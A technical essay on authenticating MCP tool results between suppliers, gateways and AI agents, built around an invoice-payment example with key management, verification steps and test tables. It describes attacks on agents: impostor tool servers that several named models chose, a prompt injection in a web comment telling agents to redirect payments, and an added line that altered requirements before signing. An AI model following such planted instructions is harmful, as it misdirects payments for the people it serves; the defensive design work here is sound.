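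The researchers also did not try sign-c on tool results, where it would need changes. Model providers put tool calls in a few well-known formats, so one definition of κ works for every tool. Tool results have no common structure, so the supplier and its customers have to agree on which fields matter. Leaving prose unsigned is also riskier in a tool result, because the model reads that prose and may act on it. The added delay would be proportionally larger as well. If an invoice server answers in 50 milliseconds, another 2.97 milliseconds would add about 6%.

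### Forwarding the original beside the edited copy

The simplest pattern for tool results is for the gateway to edit a copy and forward the signed original with it. The model gets the edited copy, while the agent's software verifies the original and takes from it any value that will affect a payment. This works for format conversion, and for merging too if the gateway keeps each supplier's signed answer separate:

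```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "3 open invoices, 4,310.00 EUR in total" }
  ],
  "_meta": {
    "example.company/signed-originals": [
      "<JWS from supplier A>",
      "<JWS from supplier B>",
      "<JWS from supplier C>"
    ]
  }
}
```

No supplier signed the total, so the agent's software has to add up the three signed amounts itself. It also needs a list of the suppliers the gateway was supposed to query, because if the gateway dropped supplier C's answer and reduced the total to match, the two remaining signatures would still verify.

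A truncated list works the same way, but the software has to carry the complete original even if the model receives only the first 20 entries.

The pattern can let secrets past the gateway's filter, because a JWS encodes its contents and a filter that searches plain text for passwords or API keys will not recognise one inside the encoded string. The gateway therefore has to decode each original and scan the decoded contents too. If it finds something the agent must not receive, it can't forward the original.

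### Redacting one field of invoice 4471

Suppose the supplier's invoices name the employee who handles them, M. Keller, and the company's gateway removes personal names before a result reaches an agent. If the supplier signed the name and account number together, the payments agent couldn't verify the account number after the gateway removed the name.

Selective disclosure solves this by letting the supplier sign a hash of the name instead of the name. SD-JWT, an IETF format built on JWS, works this way. The supplier first puts the field in a separate string, called a disclosure, with a random value called a salt:

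```text
disclosure = BASE64URL(["<random salt>", "contact", "M. Keller"])
digest     = BASE64URL(SHA-256(disclosure))
```

The digest then goes into the invoice's content, under the name `_sd`, and the supplier signs the whole object:

```json
{
  "invoice_id": "4471",
  "amount": "1250.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "_sd": ["<digest of the contact disclosure>"]
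}
```

The supplier appends the disclosure to the signed string after a tilde, and the gateway deletes it:

```text
from the supplier:   <header>.<payload>.<signature>~<disclosure>~
after the gateway:   <header>.<payload>.<signature>~
```

The signature still verifies because it never covered the disclosure. The payments agent can still rely on the IBAN, DE89370400440532013000. The agent also has a digest with no matching disclosure, which shows that the supplier included a field the agent has not received. If the gateway had replaced the name instead of deleting it, the new disclosure would not match the signed digest, and the agent would reject it. If the company's lawyers later need the real name, they can ask the supplier for the disclosure and check it against the same digest.

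Like the nonce in a request digest, the salt prevents anyone from finding the name by hashing every entry in the supplier's staff directory.

The supplier has to choose carefully which fields to make removable. If it added a removable `status` field to its invoices, a dishonest gateway could hide the word "cancelled" and the rest of the invoice would still verify. Every field that affects a payment should therefore stay in the signed object in plain form, and the payments agent should refuse an invoice that lacks any of them.

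Selective disclosure also works when the gateway truncates a result. If the supplier makes each invoice in a list of 3,000 a separate disclosure, the gateway can forward only 20, and the agent can verify those and count the 2,980 that are missing. However, the 3,000 digests would take up about 129,000 characters. The agent's software has to handle them but doesn't have to pass them to the model.

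The method can remove only whole fields that the supplier marked in advance. It doesn't help when a customer's phone number appears inside a free-text note, or when the gateway has to rewrite a sentence. The supplier also can't guess which fields each customer treats as personal. The company's signing specification already has to list the fields, so it is a sensible place to say which ones must be removable.

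### Having the gateway sign its own changes

For edits that the supplier could not foresee, the gateway can vouch for its own work. It verifies the supplier's signature, edits the result and signs a record of what it did:

```json
{
  "type": "gateway-edit-v1",
  "gateway": "mcp-gateway.company.example",
  "origin": "https://invoices.supplier.example",
  "original_sha256": "<hash of the supplier's JWS>",
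  "edited_sha256": "<hash of the edited result>",
  "changes": [
    { "action": "remove", "field": "contact", "reason": "personal data" }
  ],
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:15:01Z"
}
```

This is ARC's approach with a list of changes added. The payments agent can confirm that the gateway produced this version and that nobody has altered it since, but it has to trust that the list is complete. An attacker who took over the gateway could replace the account number and still list only the contact name as changed. An attested gateway could show which program made the edit, so the agent would only have to trust that the program is sound.

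The company can check such records afterwards if the gateway also sends each original to an archive that the payments agent cannot read. An auditor takes a sample, verifies the supplier's signatures and compares the originals with the edited results. A dishonest gateway can't hide a change by forging an original, because it can't produce the supplier's signature, and a missing original would need explaining. However, the audit may not find a false account number until after the money has been sent.

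The payments agent must also distinguish the supplier's signature from the gateway's. Otherwise, a gateway could sign a false invoice under its own name, and the agent could accept it in place of the supplier's invoice. For invoice 4471, the safest arrangement is to require the supplier's signature on the amount and account number, and to accept the gateway's signature only on text that cannot redirect a payment.

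### Routing on headers instead of bodies

Some gateways alter messages only because they have to parse them. Before July 2026, every MCP request went to the same address with the same HTTP method, and a gateway that wanted the tool's name had to hold the request and parse its JSON, as Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* explains. Ordinary rate limiters that couldn't parse MCP messages could not tell one operation from another. The current version of MCP spares the gateway this work. Besides a header with the protocol version, the client sends the method and the tool's name:

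```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_invoice
```

A server can also mark arguments for the client to copy into HTTP headers. In an example from the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this feature, the server marks a database tool's `region` argument, the client adds the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`, and a load balancer can choose between clusters in Oregon and Belgium without reading the request body. Intermediaries can read and log these values, so the proposal advises against marking passwords or personal data.

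The gateway can then use the headers to route, count and limit calls, and forward the body byte for byte. The body remains authoritative. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it. Otherwise a client could name a harmless tool in the header and call a different one in the body.

Because of that check, a gateway can rely on headers to refuse calls, but not to allow sensitive ones. Tigera notes that a gateway can safely refuse a forbidden tool on the header alone, since the server would reject a mismatched request anyway. Before allowing a payment, the gateway should still parse the body, because the arguments matter and because it would otherwise depend on another machine's check. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* likewise says that a trusted enforcement point must compare the headers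 with the body. Servers on older versions of MCP may not make this comparison, so a gateway that enforces rules from headers should first check the version header and refuse requests that lack it or name an older version.

The gateway still terminates TLS and holds the complete message in plain text. A client could in principle encrypt the body for the supplier alone and leave the headers readable, as sign-c does on the model path, but the MCP specification doesn't define an encrypted body.

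MCP defines these routing headers for requests only, so a gateway that removes personal data from results still has to parse those results. But the request's `Mcp-Name` header identifies the tool, so the gateway can use it to decide which results to parse. If the supplier leaves the contact name out of `get_invoice` results, the company could have its gateway return them unchanged and keep the filter for tools with unsigned results.

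## Verifying a result and testing that verification works

The supplier's signature provides no protection until software checks it. The software must be configured in advance with which key should have signed the invoice, and it must reject unsigned invoices as well as those with bad signatures.

### The order of checks

When the answer to the `get_invoice` call arrives, the accounts agent's software goes through these steps and stops at the first failure:

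1. It finds the expected signer. Its settings give each server a signing policy, with the server's name, keys and algorithm, and whether results must have a signature. If a signature is compulsory and this result has none, the error is `missing_signature`.
2. It recalls the supplier's key or fetches it, and confirms that nobody has revoked it (`revoked_key`). The `kid` in the JWS header can only choose among that supplier's keys. Any other value gives `wrong_signer`.
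3. It verifies the signature over the characters it received (`bad_signature`).
4. It parses the signed object and compares the server, tool, request digest and customer with its own record of the call (`request_mismatch`).
5. It checks the times (`outside_time_window`) and compares the nonce with the one it sent (`replayed`). It then deletes its copy of the nonce, so a second answer cannot match.
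6. It releases the signed content to the model.

The error names are only examples, but each check needs a different one so that a tester can tell which check rejected a result. When a check fails, the software should give the model a fixed error message and none of the rejected text, because that text could contain instructions.

JWS also allows a message to include its own public key or a link to one. The software should ignore both, because anyone can sign a false invoice and include the matching key.

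Sharif checks the time and nonce before the signature, which saves work on stale messages. Either order is safe if the software doesn't act on a message until every check has passed, and records the nonce as used only after the signature verifies. If it recorded the nonce earlier, someone who had seen the nonce could send a forged message first, and the software would then reject the genuine answer as a replay.

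### Why ordinary code has to check

A model can't reliably verify a signature, and it would have to read the invoice before deciding whether to trust it. The model also chooses tools by their descriptions, which anyone who runs a server can write.

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how often this leads a model to the wrong provider. They connected each of five models to a genuine server and an attacker's server, then asked it for a dataset that only the genuine server was supposed to fetch. Each model had 50 trials per condition. When the attacker's tool had the same name and description as the genuine one, and compatible inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked the user to clarify in the other 94%, but an unattended accounts agent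 would have no user to answer that question.

Careful wording did not help the three models that always chose wrongly, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Unique tool names wouldn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek V3 still chose the attacker's tool in half of the trials when that tool had an unrelated name and compatible inputs and was described as officially approved.

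An impostor server can sign its results with its own valid key. If the software takes the expected signer from whichever tool the model picked, the impostor's invoice passes all six steps. For a payment, the software should accept only the keys in the company's own record of the supplier it is about to pay.

### Admitting a server before its tools are used

A company can also keep unknown servers away from the model altogether. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a component called mcp-attested that decides whether an agent may use a server at all. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. Before any tool call, the host checks the following in order and refuses at the first failure:

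1. The document describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signing key and contains a signature.
3. The key is in the host's trust root, the list of signers that the company has chosen.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The company allows this signer to vouch for the sensitivity level in the document.
6. The signature verifies.
7. The level is high enough for the data involved.
8. If the document lists web hosts, the host has connected to one of them.

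In the stricter edition, the software locks the trust root at startup, so nothing can add a signer while the agent is running. Each server also has a closed list of permitted tools. If the model calls any other tool, the software refuses the call before anything reaches the network, even if the server advertises that tool. When a check on the server fails, the stricter edition refuses the connection, while the open edition returns a warning and lets the host decide whether to continue.

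Metere had a language model try to get past the tool list, and the software rejected all 27,025 distinct names the model produced. This isn't surprising, because the software compares names exactly and a more capable model would do no better, but it is still a good reason to leave the decision to code.

Admission doesn't authenticate results. The document has no field for the key that signs invoices, and a supplier can't simply add one, because under the proposal, verifiers ignore unknown fields and leave them out of the signed text. The accounts agent also connects to `mcp-gateway.company.example` rather than directly to the supplier, so the host would admit the gateway, and the gateway would have to admit the supplier.

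The component was built for Google's mail and calendar servers, which publish no such document, so for them it relies on a locally signed extension that lists the server and its permitted tools. The invoice company could likewise use a signed settings file that lists each supplier's server, tools and result-signing keys.

Microsoft's gateway specification also requires identity checks before tool access and compares each tool's current schema with a stored one to detect changes. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has not yet settled on its own approach, but its Security Interest Group's scope includes server identity and admission.

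### Finding out whose key it is

The simplest option is for the supplier to publish its public key at a fixed address under `https://invoices.supplier.example`, where the company fetches it over TLS. This ties the key to control of the domain at the time of the fetch. However, if the load balancer answers requests to that address, whoever controls the load balancer can publish a false key. The supplier can reduce this risk by also publishing the key in its DNS records. An Internet-Draft takes this approach for MCP servers, which can sign their descriptions with a key published in DNS.

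A registry collects many parties' keys in one place. In *Notarized Agents*, a trusted operator signs a file that maps each key identifier to a service and its public key, and clients may keep a copy for up to 24 hours. *Notarized Agents* presents this file as a stopgap, to be replaced in production by another way of establishing identities, such as keys published in DNS. Every client also depends on the registry's single operator. A company that pays 300 suppliers already keeps similar records of them and could add a key next to each bank account number.

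Certificates let the company trust a few authorities instead of storing every key. Maloyan and Namiot propose that agent platform vendors run certificate authorities and recognise one another's certificates. A commercial server would prove control of its domain, and an open-source server would prove control of its package registry account. Control of a package account is weak evidence of who issued an invoice, so the company should check which kind of proof an authority accepted.

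A company's infrastructure can issue workload identities, which are credentials for running programs. SPIFFE is a common standard for them, and Metere lists it as one possible basis for a trust root. The company could use these identities for its own search server or accounts agent, but the supplier runs on infrastructure the company does not control.

Pinning on first use needs no authority. The client stores the first key it receives and rejects any other key later. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* describes hosts that pin a tool publisher's key and check every later release against it. The weakness is the first contact. If an attacker already controls the gateway when the first signed invoice arrives, the agent will pin the attacker's key and then reject the supplier's genuine invoices.

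For invoices, the best time to get the key is when staff set up the supplier and confirm its bank account. They can read out a short hash of the key over the phone, calling a phone number they already had. This takes a few minutes per supplier and protects against a false key from either the website or the gateway.

### When the gateway supplies the keys

If the accounts agent asks the gateway for the supplier's key, a compromised gateway could send its own key and sign the false invoice with it, and the invoice would pass every check. The signature would then show only that the invoice and the key came from parties the gateway chose.

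The same circularity can be harder to notice when the company's inspecting proxy handles all outgoing traffic, because a key fetched "directly" from the supplier still passes through that proxy in plain text. The party that provides a credential also shouldn't choose where the verifier checks whether the credential has been withdrawn, because that party could choose a server that always returns "valid". Sharif therefore requires the verifier to get the server's address from the authority or from the verifier's own settings.

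The verifying software has the same problem. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if their keys and policies arrive in an installation package that the relay's operator distributes, the package's authenticity has to be established some other way. The operator's signature wouldn't be enough, because a dishonest operator could sign a malicious package. The company should get its verifier from a different supplier than its gateway, or build it from source code it has reviewed. It should also put the gateway and the list of supplier keys under different administrators.

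### Replacing and revoking keys

To replace the key `supplier-2026-1` with `supplier-2027-1`, the supplier should first publish the new key, then wait at least as long as customers keep old copies of the key list before signing with it. With the 24-hour limit in *Notarized Agents*, that means at least a day. The supplier should keep the old public key available so that customers can check earlier invoices.

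Customers who pinned the old key need a reason to accept the new one. For routine changes, the supplier can sign the new key with the old one. If the old key was stolen, customers can't rely on that signature, because the thief could sign a replacement key the same way. Staff then have to confirm the new key by phone again.

Revocation is how customers learn to stop accepting a key before it expires. If a key is stolen, the delay depends on how soon somebody reports it and how often customers refresh their information. Maloyan and Namiot propose that authorities act on emergencies within four hours, with hourly updates to verifiers. Sharif's default is to refresh the list every five minutes. If the company pays out a million euros a month, that averages about 33,000 euros a day, so a copy of the key list kept for 24 hours is too old for large payments.

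Frequent refreshes also have a drawback. Under Sharif's rules, a verifier that uses revocation lists must reject messages if it can't reach the list and its stored copy is too old. With the default settings, an outage of more than five minutes at the authority would stop payments. The company could keep the short limit for large payments and allow a day for small ones.

### Checking a stored invoice after its key has expired

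An auditor may need to verify invoice 4471 two years later, after the supplier has retired the key. Retiring a key does not change the signature check, so Verify(pk, m, σ) still accepts. The auditor also has to know whether the supplier signed it while the key was valid.

If the key expired normally and nobody stole it, the `issued_at` time in the invoice is reasonable evidence. After a theft it proves nothing, because the thief can sign a new invoice and date it a year earlier. *Notarized Agents* solves this with a public log that only allows additions. The log records its own time for each entry, and independent witnesses sign the log's state. The receipts in that design come from the service that an agent calls, but the same rule works for invoices:

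```text
accept a stored invoice if
    the signature verifies with the archived public key
    and log_time < key_expiry
    and (the key was never revoked, or log_time < revoked_at)
```

The thief can backdate the invoice but not the log entry. But if the theft happened on March 3 and the supplier set `revoked_at` to March 10, a false invoice logged on March 5 would pass. The supplier should therefore use the earliest likely date of the theft, even though this will make some genuine invoices fail.

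Sharif's revocation list includes the withdrawn credentials and the time of the list's last update, but not when each credential was revoked. A verifier with only that list can't determine whether an old invoice was signed before or after the revocation. It would have to reject every invoice signed under that credential, including those signed before a routine replacement.

The company should save the evidence when the invoice arrives, because the supplier may later remove the old key from its website. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal for infrastructure that connects agents, recommends keeping enough data to recompute the signed object and show where the verifying key came from. For invoice 4471, that means saving the complete JWS, the public key and its source, the revocation status at the time, and the log entry. The company's own timestamp would satisfy its auditors, but the supplier could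 reasonably dispute it.

An agent that reads old results from storage needs the same checks. The memory system in *MutMem* (2026) releases a record only if its signature, content hash, certificate chain and revocation timing all pass verification.

### When the signature is missing

In a downgrade attack, the attacker removes the signature so that the receiver treats the result as ordinary unsigned data. The attacker needs no key and no weakness in the cryptography. The attack works only if the receiver accepts unsigned results from a supplier that signs, so the receiver has to treat `missing_signature` as a failure wherever the company expects a signature.

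AttestMCP, the extension by Maloyan and Namiot, has three modes for servers that don't authenticate their messages. Permissive mode accepts them with a warning, prompt mode asks the user, and strict mode rejects them. Once a server has presented valid credentials, the client remembers this and warns the user if they are later missing. Luo and colleagues instead store a signing policy for each route before any traffic arrives. Applied to invoices, the policies compare like this:

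| Policy | Unsigned invoice from a supplier that signs | Unsigned invoice from a supplier that has never signed |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Accepted with a warning | Accepted with a warning |
| Prompt | A person decides | A person decides |
| Strict | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pinned for each route | Rejected | Accepted as unsigned |

Suppose 40 of the company's 300 suppliers sign their invoices. Strict mode would block the other 260, and permissive mode would leave the 40 exposed. Prompt mode needs someone to read each request, and nobody is available to do that during an overnight payment run. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to click "Allow" out of habit, and to stay in permissive mode if most servers remain unsigned. Per-route pinning suits a gradual rollout best, because each supplier gets full protection as soon as it starts to sign.

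An agent with a pinned policy will reject the result if an intermediary removes or forges a signature, claims that the supplier doesn't sign, or sends the request to a different server. Luo and colleagues find that the only attack left is to stop forwarding messages, which the customer will notice. An attacker could still use repeated outages to persuade staff to turn verification off, so the company needs another way to pay urgent invoices without accepting unsigned data, such as phoning the supplier.

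Sharif's defence against downgrades has the client and server both sign a hash of the opening exchange in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so that each can detect changes to the security settings. The current version of MCP no longer has that exchange. Even in older versions, a client that receives no security settings in the server's reply may continue without verification unless its own configuration sets a minimum level. Clients would therefore still need a policy stored in advance.

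### An acceptance test for the invoice deployment

The company can test all of this with a test supplier, test keys and a bank account that holds no real money. Metere's published test cases are a good model. Each starts from a valid document, changes one thing and specifies the check that should reject it. While writing such tests, Metere found that an earlier version of the verifier accepted a valid document from the wrong web host.

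Unless the table says otherwise, each test starts with a fresh, correctly signed invoice.

| Action | Expected outcome | What a wrong outcome reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Send the genuine invoice | Accepted | The verifier has the wrong key or rejects everything |
| Change one digit of the signed account number | `bad_signature` | The software reads the signed object without verifying it |
| Change the number only in the unsigned text copy | Accepted, and the payment uses the signed number | The software or the model reads the wrong copy |
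| Remove the signature | `missing_signature` | The software falls back to unsigned invoices |
| Replay yesterday's answer to the same request | `replayed` | The software doesn't compare the nonce |
| Swap the answers for invoices 4470 and 4471 | `request_mismatch` for both | The software doesn't compare the request digest |
| Sign with another supplier's valid key | `wrong_signer`, or `bad_signature` if the header names the right key | The verifier accepts any key it knows |
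| Reorder the JSON fields around the JWS | Accepted | Harmless changes by the gateway will block payments |
| Set the verifier's clock eight days ahead | `outside_time_window` | The software ignores the seven-day expiry |
| Set the verifier's clock 30 seconds back | Accepted | Small clock differences will block new invoices |
| Sign with a revoked key | `revoked_key` | The verifier doesn't refresh its revocation list |

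The tester should compare the error names as well as the verdicts. If the software rejects the swapped invoices as `replayed`, the rejection came from the nonce check, and the digest check may not exist. For every rejected invoice, the tester should also confirm that none of its text reached the model and that no payment went out.

Both agents need the test, but the payments agent did not choose the nonce, so its replay test is to deliver the same valid invoice twice and confirm that the agent pays only once. The test should run through the real gateway, and again after each update to the gateway, the agents or their MCP library, since any of these updates can change how the software handles a message.

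### How many genuine results the check will block

A false rejection is a genuine result that fails verification, usually because of a formatting difference or a wrong clock. A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but at 100,000 calls a day it blocks

```text
100,000 × 0.001 = 100 genuine results a day
```

If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, that is more than eight hours of work a day. Staff who find that nearly every alert comes from a formatting fault will probably assume the same about an alert caused by a real attack.

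The evidence for lower rates is thin. The 694 model replies that Luo and colleagues checked are too few to rule out a rate of about 0.4%, or 400 a day at this volume. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 genuine results in a row without a false rejection:

```text
0.999ⁿ < 0.05,   so   n ≥ 2,995
```

At 100,000 calls a day, that many results arrive in about 43 minutes. The company can collect them by running the verifier on live traffic before it blocks anything, as long as it sets a date to start blocking. The calculation assumes failures are independent, but formatting faults tend to affect one supplier or tool at a time. If the gateway re-encodes the name of one of 300 equally busy suppliers inside signed text, all of that supplier's invoices could fail while the overall failure rate is only 0.33%. The trial should therefore run until it includes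 results from every supplier and tool, even if that takes much longer.

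## Passing results to other agents, and what a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the accounts agent has received invoice 4471 and the supplier's signature has passed every check. The agent now has to tell the payments agent what to pay. It can forward the signed invoice, send only the account number, or have its model write a summary. The choice determines how much the payments agent can verify for itself.

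### The original, a field and a summary

| What the accounts agent sends | What the payments agent can verify | What it takes on the accounts agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| The signed original | The supplier signed this amount and account number | That the company has approved the invoice |
| The account number alone | Nothing about the supplier | Where the number came from and which invoice it belongs to |
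| A model-written summary | Who wrote the summary, if the accounts agent signs it | Every fact in it |

The accounts agent can forward the signed original, a 796-character string, unchanged. The payments agent can then repeat every check except the nonce comparison. The supplier's signature doesn't show that anybody at the company approved the payment, so the accounts agent should state that the payment was approved and sign that statement itself.

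The supplier signed the invoice as a whole, so an account number copied out of it has no proof of origin. The accounts agent could have taken the number from another invoice or from its own memory. Selective disclosure, which lets a gateway remove one field, can also let an agent send one field with proof. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes a holder who shows an address to one verifier and a birthdate to another, both from the same signed object. The accounts agent could likewise give a fraud-screening service the account number without the amount.

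The supplier would have to make the amount removable in advance, which is unwise in an invoice used for payment. It would be simpler for the supplier to sign a separate statement giving its bank account details, which the company can show to anyone who needs only those.

Fett and colleagues also define an optional proof of who is presenting the data. The holder signs a hash of the signed object together with a nonce and the intended verifier's name. The payments agent could verify that the supplier signed the invoice and that the accounts agent passed it on for this task. But the supplier would have to put the accounts agent's public key in the invoice, and suppliers usually don't know which agents their customers run.

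A summary has a different author from the document it summarizes. Suppose the model writes, "Invoice 4471 is for 1,250.00 euros and should go to the supplier's usual account this week." The supplier did not sign this sentence, and the invoice mentions neither a usual account nor a deadline. If the accounts agent signs the sentence, the payments agent can verify that the accounts agent wrote it. The supplier's signature covers only the invoice, even if the invoice and the summary arrive in one message.

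### Keeping a link from a summary to its source

The accounts agent can record which signed result each statement came from, and then sign the record:

```json
{
  "type": "derived-result-v1",
  "author": "accounts-agent.company.example",
  "method": "model summary",
  "text": "Invoice 4471 is for 1,250.00 euros.",
  "source": {
    "jws_sha256": "<hash of the supplier's JWS>",
    "field": "content.amount",
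    "value": "1250.00"
  }
}
```

The accounts agent sends the supplier's JWS along with this record, or stores it where the payments agent can fetch it. The payments agent verifies both signatures, hashes the JWS, and confirms that the named field has the stated value.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed version of this link. Each receipt records where a claim appears in the agent's answer, the exact passage it cites, the version of the source, and a digest of the agent's steps in order. Another digest covers all four, so a valid citation should fail verification if somebody moves it to a different claim or run.

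In tests, the receipts caught 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. Most of the improvement came from binding the pieces together. When the system stored the citation and the log of steps separately, it caught only 18% of the attacks that moved a claim. Giving both the same run number raised this to 23%, and the full receipt raised it to 99%.

A valid link shows which passage the agent cited, but the passage may not support the claim. In another test, the verifier rejected all 144 receipts with structural changes, such as a wrong hash or quote. But its simple check for support, which looks mainly for shared words, accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. For example, "Invoice 4471 is not payable" shares most of its words with "Invoice 4471 is payable", though it means the opposite.

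A stricter test that looks for conflicts between claim and source did better, with a false acceptance rate of 7.3% on 384 pairs of claims and passages. The rate rose to 9.4% for kinds of error that were new to the test. Hu and colleagues also trust the software that records what each tool returned. Their receipts therefore don't show that the supplier wrote the invoice, which is why the record above needs the supplier's JWS.

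*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* distinguishes what a tool returned from what the model inferred. The model labels each of its statements as, for example, direct tool output, an inference, a report of an empty result, or a statement without evidence. "The supplier sent two reminders" might be direct output, while "the supplier is losing patience" is an inference. Software then compares the statements with facts it extracted from the tool's output.

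On 1,800 test responses, two-thirds of them with planted errors, the system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. It also relies on models to supply the labels, which they did in 85% to 92% of responses. The software treats unlabelled responses as having no evidence.

These error rates may be acceptable for a note to a colleague, but not for a bank transfer. The payments agent should take the amount and account number from the supplier's signed object and leave the summary for people to read.

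### Requirements that were wrong before signing

Agents also pass each other instructions, and a signature on an instruction has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues studied a pipeline in which one agent, the orchestrator, reads a user's request and passes its requirements on. Two worker agents each propose values for some of the settings, and a merger agent combines them into a final decision. The 48 synthetic tasks concerned IT access, finance approval and vendor onboarding. Each had two mandatory requirements, and the researchers wrote the user's other preferences to favor choices that would break a particular one of them.

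In the signed version, the pipeline works as follows:

1. The orchestrator's model writes a list of requirements. Each has an exact quotation from the request and a rule that code can evaluate, such as a limit on a setting.
2. Ordinary code drops any item whose quotation is not in the request, then signs the list.
3. Code at the receiving end verifies the signature and stops the run if it fails.
4. Code checks the merger's decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets a single chance to correct it, and after that the system refuses to act.

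The study compared this with free text, plain structured JSON, JSON with a second model as checker, an unsigned list with the same code checks, and a signed list containing the correct requirements, written without a model. It tested all six versions on 48 tasks under five conditions: no attack, a relay that shortened the message, and three attacks. This made 1,440 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. An outcome counted as unsafe if the system acted on a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

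| Attack | Structured JSON | Unsigned list with checks | Signed list with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intermediary changes a requirement | 91.7% unsafe | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| A false tool result tells a worker that a requirement has changed | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A false tool result tells the merger that a requirement is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All three | 69.4% | 35.4% | 9.0% |

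The main result is that unsafe outcomes fell from 69.4% of attacked runs with JSON to 9.0% with the signed list, a difference of 60.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 51.4 to 69.4). Signing accounts for less than half of this drop. Out of 144 attacked runs, 100 were unsafe with JSON, 51 with the unsigned list and 13 with the signed list, so the code checks prevented 49 unsafe outcomes and the signature another 38. In all 38 cases, an intermediary had changed a requirement, and without a signature the code enforced the changed version.

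The system became safer mainly by refusing to act. When an intermediary changed a requirement, the signed version stopped in 97.9% of runs and completed none of the tasks. Without an attack, it reached a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, the same rate as plain JSON. Code also caught more violations than a model with the same information. Of 61 first decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the model flagged 59.0%.

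Signed lists helped two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, only when an intermediary changed a requirement. Without an attack, these models rarely broke requirements, and signed lists did slightly worse than plain JSON, with unsafe outcomes of 11.1% against 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7% against 8.3% for gemma-4-12b. Some lists contained mistakes, which the code also enforced.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the step before signing. They added one adversarial line to the text that the orchestrator reads, which led the orchestrator's model to drop or change a requirement in the list. The code then signed the altered list as usual.

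| Model | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe with one added line | With pre-signing checks as well | Benign requests refused by the checks | Change in correct decisions on benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 0.0 points |

In all of these unsafe outcomes, the list was already wrong when the code signed it, and the signature was valid. The check on quotations didn't help, because the added line was part of the text that the orchestrator received. With the correct list, Qwen3-8B had no unsafe outcomes in any of the five original conditions, so the remaining risk came from how the model had extracted the requirements.

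The last three columns concern a set of checks that run between extraction and signing. The researchers specify eight and tested six, which can be paraphrased like this:

- Every item has a supporting quotation in the request.
- Items from forwarded text do not become mandatory without confirmation.
- An item is mandatory only if its quotation contains a word such as "must" or "only".
- The list covers every sentence in the request that contains such a word.
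- Each exception stays attached to the rule it modifies.
- If any check fails, the system refuses to sign.

The two untested checks would have a person confirm requirements with irreversible effects, and would record enough for others to repeat the checks later.

When applied to the recorded runs, the six checks blocked all 76 unsafe outcomes that the added line had caused. All 76 cases failed the completeness check, while labelling forwarded text changed no decisions. Some refusals of benign requests were justified. Of the 22 refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in an unsafe outcome, 11 had already ended without a decision, and only four would have produced a correct decision.

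The perfect blocking rate is a best case because the attacks used three fixed templates, and the checks' word lists contained phrases from those templates. An attacker who worded the line differently might get past the checks.

### What carries over to tool results

Chen and colleagues signed requirements that one agent passed to another, not tool results, so their percentages can't serve as estimates for signed invoices. An invoice server normally reads the amount from a database, so no model has to extract it from text before signing.

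The weakness carries over wherever a model writes the content to be signed. Suppose the supplier's AI reads account details from an emailed PDF and its server signs the output. If the AI misreads the PDF or follows text hidden in it, the company receives a false invoice with a valid signature. The same applies to the accounts agent's signed summary. A supplier should therefore sign values as close as possible to the database that holds them and, before signing, check any value that a model extracted.

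The result also applies to the message from the accounts agent to the payments agent, which A2A leaves unsigned. If that message contains an instruction such as "pay only invoices due this month", a signature protects it in the queue, but somebody still has to check that the instruction matches what the finance staff asked for.

### Authentic, unaltered, true and safe to read

A valid signature can support the claims that a particular key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't establish that the data is true or that a model can safely read it. These claims can come apart in different ways:

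| Claim | Genuine invoice | Signed web page with hostile instructions | False invoice from a compromised server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected key signed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody has altered it since | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its facts are true | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A model can safely read it | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a web-fetching tool signs every page it returns, and the accounts agent uses it to look up payment terms on a supplier's help page. The terms are correct, but a visitor has posted a comment telling AI agents to send payments to a different account, which is a prompt injection inside an authentic result. The tool's signature proves that the tool returned exactly this page, but the tool wrote none of it. A signature from the website would not help either, because the site did publish the comment.

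Suppose an attacker has taken over the supplier's invoice server and changed the account number in its database. The server signs the false invoice with the supplier's real key, and both agents accept it. A prompt injection filter finds nothing, because the invoice contains only ordinary data. Keeping the key in separate hardware would stop the attacker from copying it, but the attacker could still make the server request signatures. The company could catch the false number by checking it against its list of confirmed accounts. If the company has already paid, the signature still helps it show that the false invoice was signed with the supplier's key.

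An honest server can also sign something misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines tools whose formatted output misstates what their code did. Its audit instructions are to look for output that omits how much the tool searched, whether it cut a list short, or whether a value is an estimate. If the supplier's server returns its first 50 open invoices without indicating that there are more, the accounts agent may report a total that is far too low, even though every invoice is genuine and the signature is valid.

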